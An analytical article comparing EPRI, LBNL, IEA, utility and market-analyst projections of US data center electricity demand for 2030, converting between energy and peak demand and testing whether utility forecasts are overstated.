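EPRI publishes data center electricity use for its low and high scenarios. The figure for the medium scenario follows from data centers' 13% share of total electricity use, if all other use is the same in each scenario.

In less than two years, EPRI's lowest scenario rose to 380 TWh, close to the 404 TWh of its highest scenario in May 2024, which assumed rapid AI growth. The change since October 2024 is smaller because that study's high scenario was already near 485 TWh. EPRI says its projections rose by about 60%, which fits the October range better than the May one. It attributes the rise mainly to a surge in projects that developers had announced or started building over the previous 18 months.

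Counting projects also shows where the growth will happen, which a national count of chips can't. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study, projects that data centers will use 39% to 57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, up from about a quarter. Seven more states pass 20% in the medium scenario.

### From announced capacity to electricity use

To convert projects into terawatt-hours, EPRI has to estimate what share of their capacity data centers will use. Blanford and colleagues put IT capacity at 35 to 44 GW in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. The average draw in 2024, including cooling, was about 20 to 22 GW, or 46% to 63% of IT capacity. In 2030 that share is 77% in the low scenario and 68% in the high one.

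EPRI's projection therefore also assumes that each gigawatt of capacity will use more electricity than it did in 2024. If the ratio stayed at 63%, the low scenario would come to about 310 TWh instead of 380, and the high one to about 730 instead of 790. Some increase is plausible, because new buildings take time to fill and, as EPRI noted in its October 2024 study, electricity use lags behind capacity when capacity is growing fast. But in the high scenario capacity is still growing fast in 2030, so many buildings would be partly empty then too.

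The same lag is one reason EPRI warns against reading announced capacity as peak demand. New data centers take several years to reach full operation, and even then their peak is usually well below their stated maximum. EPRI calls announced capacity "a pipeline indicator, not a near-term peak forecast." EPRI has also published more than one gigawatt figure for the same scenario, and they are easy to confuse. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026) gives 94 GW for the high scenario, against 132 GW of IT capacity. The 94 GW is close to the average draw of 90 GW that 790 TWh implies, so it probably isn't a peak either.

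### What EPRI's pipeline would miss

EPRI's weakest assumption is the share of projects that will open. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, expects 51% of the giant projects proposed from 2021 to 2024 to shrink or never open. That makes EPRI's high scenario, which assumes that every project in advanced planning is completed, look optimistic. The medium scenario is harder to judge, because Uptime doesn't separate early plans from advanced ones and counts projects that shrink slightly together with those that never open.

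EPRI's projection could also be too low, because developers haven't announced every data center that will be open in 2030. EPRI said in 2024 that a developer could build and connect a data center in as little as one to two years, so a project first announced in 2027 could be running by 2030 without being in the February 2026 pipeline. EPRI argues that today's announcements still give a view of 2030, given how long projects take and what hardware makers plan to produce over the next three to five years.

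More efficient servers are a smaller concern for the first few years. EPRI's Tom Wilson said in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* that a much better server would have to be adopted very quickly to affect power demand much through 2028.

A shortage of chips could matter more. EPRI has no scenario in which data centers open on time but their owners can't get enough servers to fill them. If the memory shortage lasts as long as the IEA expects, some data centers that open in 2027 will use less electricity than their capacity suggests, and EPRI's count of projects would not show it.

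## The projections converted to the same units and tested

At an 80% load factor, each gigawatt of peak demand corresponds to about 7.0 TWh a year. This ratio converts the utilities' 90 GW of data center growth to energy and the other projections to peak demand.

| Projection | Period | Calculation | Growth (TWh) | Growth (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL, all high values | 2024–2030 | 843 − 192 | 651 | 93 |
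| Utilities, added up by Grid Strategies | 2025–2030 | 90 × 7.0 | about 630 | 90 |
| EPRI, high | 2024–2030 | 790 − 185 | about 605 | 86 |
| LBNL, Reference Case | 2024–2030 | 649 − 192 | 457 | 65 |
| EPRI, medium | 2024–2030 | 575 − 185 | about 390 | 56 |
| LBNL, all low values | 2024–2030 | 521 − 192 | 329 | 47 |
| IEA, April 2025 | 2024–2030 | Stated as growth | about 240 | 34 |
| EPRI, low | 2024–2030 | 380 − 185 | about 195 | 28 |

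The 185 TWh subtracted in the EPRI rows is about the middle of the 177 to 192 TWh that EPRI estimates data centers used in 2024.

The utilities' total is near the top of both LBNL's and EPRI's ranges. It is almost 40% above LBNL's Reference Case and more than two and a half times the IEA's figure.

### What would change the comparison

Grid Strategies measures growth from 2025, while the others measure it from 2024. In LBNL's Reference Case, data centers use about 234 TWh in 2025, so growth from that year is 415 TWh, or 59 GW. A newer IEA forecast, which starts in 2025, expects US electricity use to rise by more than 420 TWh by 2030. Data centers account for about half of that increase, or about 210 TWh (30 GW). Measuring all the projections from 2025 would therefore widen the gap between the utilities and the others by about 4 to 6 GW.

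Removing cryptocurrency mining from the utilities' total would narrow the gap with LBNL and the IEA by an unknown amount. Adding the self-powered data centers that some utilities leave out would widen it, perhaps by a lot, since the IEA thinks data centers could have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030.

The load factor affects the comparison more than the starting year does. At a 60% load factor, the growth in LBNL's Reference Case is 87 GW, close to the 90 GW the utilities expect. At 50% it is 104 GW, and the two forecasts are equal at 58%. Converted to energy, the utilities' 90 GW is 394 TWh a year at 50% and 757 TWh at 96%, the load factor of all new demand in the utility filings.

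A load factor of 58% is far below what large data centers achieve, so it makes sense only if the 90 GW includes a lot of capacity that customers will reserve but not use. It probably includes some. But according to Wilson's *Increasing the Certainty and Transparency of Load Forecasts* (2026), utilities almost never include all the requests they receive in a forecast, so most have already made some correction.

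### Percentages of different totals

EPRI's medium scenario puts data centers at 13% of US electricity in 2030, or about 575 TWh. LBNL's Reference Case projects a lower share, 11.8%, but more electricity, 649 TWh. The same is true at the top of the ranges, where EPRI's 17% is 790 TWh and LBNL's 15.3% is 843 TWh.

The shares differ because each organization divides by a different electricity total. In LBNL's report, Smith and colleagues divide 649 TWh by NERC's forecast for 2030, about 5,500 TWh (649 ÷ 0.118). EPRI's figures imply totals of about 4,220 TWh in its low scenario (380 ÷ 0.09) and 4,650 TWh in its high one (790 ÷ 0.17). Dividing LBNL's 649 TWh by the larger EPRI total would give a share of 14% instead of 11.8%.

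Part of the difference is already present in the 2024 totals. EPRI expects total US load to grow by 2% a year in the low scenario and 3.6% in the high one. Working backwards from 2030 at these rates gives a 2024 total of about 3,750 TWh in both scenarios. LBNL's figures for that year, 192 TWh of data center use and a 4.7% share of the US total, imply about 4,090 TWh. EPRI seems to define total electricity use more narrowly, which by itself would raise its percentages by almost a tenth. The rest comes from differences in how much electricity the forecasters expect homes, factories and other customers to use.

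| | Period | Growth in all use (TWh) | Data centers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Strategies, with the SPP update | 2025–2030 | 1,394 | about 630 | about 764 |
| NERC's total, with LBNL's data centers | 2024–2030 | 1,383 | 457 | 926 |
| EPRI, high | 2024–2030 | about 890 | about 605 | about 280 |
| EPRI, low | 2024–2030 | about 470 | about 195 | about 280 |
| IEA, *Electricity 2026* | 2025–2030 | over 420 | about 210 | about 210 |

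The utilities expect electricity use to grow by 1,256 TWh in five years even without the SPP update, about three times as much as the IEA expects. Data centers account for about half of the difference. The forecasts for everything else vary more than those for data centers, ranging from 210 to 926 TWh.

### Why data centers are 33% of growth in one estimate and 55% in another

Smith and colleagues get the 926 TWh in the table by subtracting their own data center estimates from the national totals. This implies that all other electricity use would grow by 24% in six years and that data centers would account for only 33% of total growth. Wilson and colleagues, using forecasts from many of the same utilities, attribute about 55% of growth to data centers.

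Two differences explain the gap. First, the 55% is a share of growth in peak demand. The data center share of energy growth is about 45% (630 of 1,394 TWh), because the conversion assumes an 80% load factor for data centers while the filings imply 96% for all new demand. Second, LBNL projects less data center growth than the utilities do. Its 457 TWh is 33% of 1,383 TWh, a total almost identical to Grid Strategies'.

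The makeup of the 926 TWh is less clear. Smith and colleagues calculate it by assuming that NERC's forecast includes the same data center use as their own. That is probably wrong, because NERC's forecast comes from the utilities and grid operators. If the utilities and grid operators expect 630 TWh of data center growth, about 170 TWh of the 926 TWh is for data centers that LBNL doesn't expect. Electricity use outside data centers would still rise by about 750 TWh, or 19%.

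Unrealistic load factors may explain some of the remainder. Subtracting data centers from Grid Strategies' totals leaves 76 GW of peak growth and 764 TWh of energy growth, which implies a load factor of 115%. Growth in off-peak use could account for that. But if utilities assume that data centers run at full power all year, 90 GW of data centers would use 788 TWh. That would leave 606 TWh of other growth, with a more believable load factor of 91%.

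Some of the other growth is presumably real. Utilities expect about 30 GW from manufacturing and other industry, roughly half of it in Texas. ERCOT's forecast includes 8 GW for making hydrogen, and Wilson and colleagues found no other forecast with a substantial amount. They add that it is unclear how changes in federal policy will affect these projects. If the hydrogen plants aren't built, the industrial growth will be about a quarter smaller.

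LBNL's data center estimate could also be too low. At the top of its range, data centers would account for 47% of the growth in NERC's total, and other use would rise by 732 TWh. That increase is still more than three times the IEA's figure, so a higher data center estimate can't explain most of the gap.

### The claim that utilities forecast 25 GW too much

Wilson and colleagues base their estimate of a 25 GW overstatement on two figures from outside the utilities. In May 2024, the investment bank TD Cowen used expected chip shipments to project that data centers would need 65 GW of new power by 2030. Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects, listed about 60 GW of planned projects in October 2025.

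The report describes the overstatement as 40%, which is 25 GW as a share of the 65 GW benchmark (38% before rounding). The same 25 GW is 28% of the 90 GW forecast, so a planner would need to cut the forecast by 28% to reach 65 GW. A 40% cut would give 54 GW, which is below both benchmarks. The 28% cut would lower total peak growth from 166 GW to 141 GW.

Neither benchmark is strong. TD Cowen's projection was almost 18 months old when Grid Strategies used it, and developers announced many projects in that time. Cleanview's list may be incomplete, and it includes only projects due to open by 2029. On the other hand, Grid Strategies counted each project at full capacity, although some will still be adding equipment in 2030. Wilson and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen publications and write that other market analysts also expected growth well below 90 GW, but they give no figures. Wilson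 presented the same two benchmarks in February 2026 without updating them.

Other forecasters have since raised their projections. In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast 118 GW of US data center capacity in 2030, 52% more than it had forecast in December 2025 (*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*, 2026). It raised the forecast mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects.

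S&P Global's data center analysts, 451 Research, made an even larger change. In June 2025 they expected data centers to need 58 GW of grid power by the end of that year and 117 GW by 2030. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that they now put the 2030 figure at 183 GW and the 2025 figure at 64.4 GW, which is 11% more than they forecast six months before the end of the year. Expected growth from 2025 to 2030 has doubled, from 59 GW to 119 GW.

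These revisions are compatible with the claim that 90 GW is too high. BloombergNEF's 118 GW includes existing data centers and measures capacity, not peak demand. If operators used that capacity as heavily as in EPRI's high scenario, where average draw is 68% of IT capacity, the data centers would consume about 700 TWh a year. That is about 470 TWh more than LBNL's figure for 2025, or 67 GW of growth at an 80% load factor.

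S&P's gigawatt figures need a similar adjustment. LBNL's 234 TWh for 2025 corresponds to a peak of about 33 GW, roughly half of S&P's 64.4 GW. S&P includes cryptocurrency mining, but its energy figures are also much higher than LBNL's. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts data center use at 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030. If S&P's gigawatt figures are still about twice LBNL's in 2030, its 119 GW of growth is equivalent to a little over 60 GW on LBNL's measure.

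These conversions are rough, and the S&P one assumes that the ratio stays the same. Still, they put the newer forecasts closer to TD Cowen's 65 GW than to 90 GW. An overstatement of 20 to 30 GW remains plausible, though Grid Strategies gave little evidence for it. EPRI's medium scenario and the IEA's forecast would make the overstatement larger, while the high ends of LBNL's and EPRI's ranges would almost eliminate it.

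The grid's record is also evidence against 90 GW. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. Utilities would have to connect an average of 18 GW a year for five years to reach 90 GW, and 13 GW a year to reach even 65 GW. BloombergNEF expects on-site gas plants to make up much of the difference, and its 2035 forecast requires 48 GW of them if the grid can't connect data centers faster than it has so far. Data centers that run on these plants would add to BloombergNEF's total but not necessarily to the demand that utilities serve, so a higher BloombergNEF forecast doesn't show that the utilities are right.

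BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center are behind 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined capacity of 87 GW. It concludes that these projects have a higher risk of problems, but not that the companies will cancel them.

Chip supply may be another limit. According to Utility Dive, the consultancy London Economics International calculated that the projected US data center load in 2030 would require 90% of the world's chip supply, which it called unrealistic. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned the study. BloombergNEF's chip-based scenario for 2023 to 2033 puts about 64% of new capacity (207 of 325 GW) in the United States. If the United States got 64% of the chips instead of 90%, it could support about 30% less load than projected, assuming the same global supply.

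PJM's January 2026 forecast, published after Grid Strategies' total, has lower peaks through 2032 than the previous year's (American Public Power Association, 2026). Wilson and colleagues had expected an increase. PJM attributed the reduction to new forecasts for electric vehicles and the economy, and to better vetting of requests from data centers and other large loads. Large loads accounted for the biggest part of the summer 2026 reduction, 0.7% of peak demand.

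James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, also said in November 2026 that speculation by developers had inflated lists of connection requests across the country, especially in ERCOT (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra sells electricity, so it has little reason to play down demand. But Burke was talking about requests, and ERCOT had already made large cuts to those before Grid Strategies used ERCOT's forecast.

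### Demand in 2025 and 2026

US electricity use rose by 2.8% in 2024, when a hot summer increased demand, and by 2.1% in 2025, according to the IEA. In October 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expected growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, as reported in Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). It expected use by the commercial sector, which includes data centers, to grow faster, by 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027.

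The utility filings imply that electricity use will grow 5.2% a year from 2025 to 2030, or 5.7% with the SPP update. If use grows only as fast as the EIA expects through 2027, it would have to grow about 7.5% a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach the filings' 5,591 TWh, which is about the average rate of the 1960s. Reaching the updated total of 5,729 TWh would take 8.4% a year, close to the 1950s average.

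Growth has been slow so far but could speed up later, because many of the data centers in the forecasts haven't opened yet. Data centers also still account for a small part of US electricity use. In LBNL's Reference Case, their use rises by 22% in 2025, but that adds only 42 TWh, or about 1% of the US total.

The 42 TWh of growth in 2025 is a model estimate, but it gives a sense of how much faster data centers would have to grow to meet each forecast. To match the utilities' forecast, they would have to add an average of 126 TWh a year from 2025 to 2030, three times as much as in 2025. LBNL's Reference Case requires 83 TWh a year, about twice as much as in 2025. The IEA's forecast requires about 42 TWh a year, about the same as in 2025. That looks low, since S&P's figures for 2025 were higher than the IEA's forecast and developers have announced so many projects since it was published.

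However, LBNL's Reference Case is hard to reconcile with the EIA's forecast. In the Reference Case, data centers add about 68 TWh in 2026 and 63 TWh in 2027. That is about three quarters of all the growth the EIA expects in 2026 and more than 90% in 2027. The EIA also expects industrial use to grow by 2.7% in 2027. Unless households and other businesses use less electricity, either LBNL's estimate for those years is too high or the EIA's is too low.

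Electricity use outside data centers grew far more slowly in 2025 than NERC's total implies. Total use rose by about 86 TWh, so if data centers added 42 TWh, all other customers added about 44 TWh. The 926 TWh that remains in NERC's total after subtracting data centers would require growth of 154 TWh a year. One year is limited evidence, and the IEA notes that a colder winter raised heating demand in 2025, which if anything makes the underlying growth smaller. This suggests that the 926 TWh reflects extra data centers and unrealistic load factors, not just new factories and electric cars.

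Utilities' 2022 forecasts of peak demand in 2025 seem to have been too low, as their 2025 filings put the peak 7 GW higher. The 2022 filings also imply electricity use of about 4,256 TWh in 2025, which the 2025 filings raised to 4,335 TWh. But in November 2026 the EIA expected generation to rise by 2.7% to almost 4,390 TWh in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026), which implies generation of about 4,275 TWh in 2025. Generation and the utilities' totals don't cover exactly the same electricity, but the 2022 forecast of electricity use seems to have been closer than the 2025 forecast.
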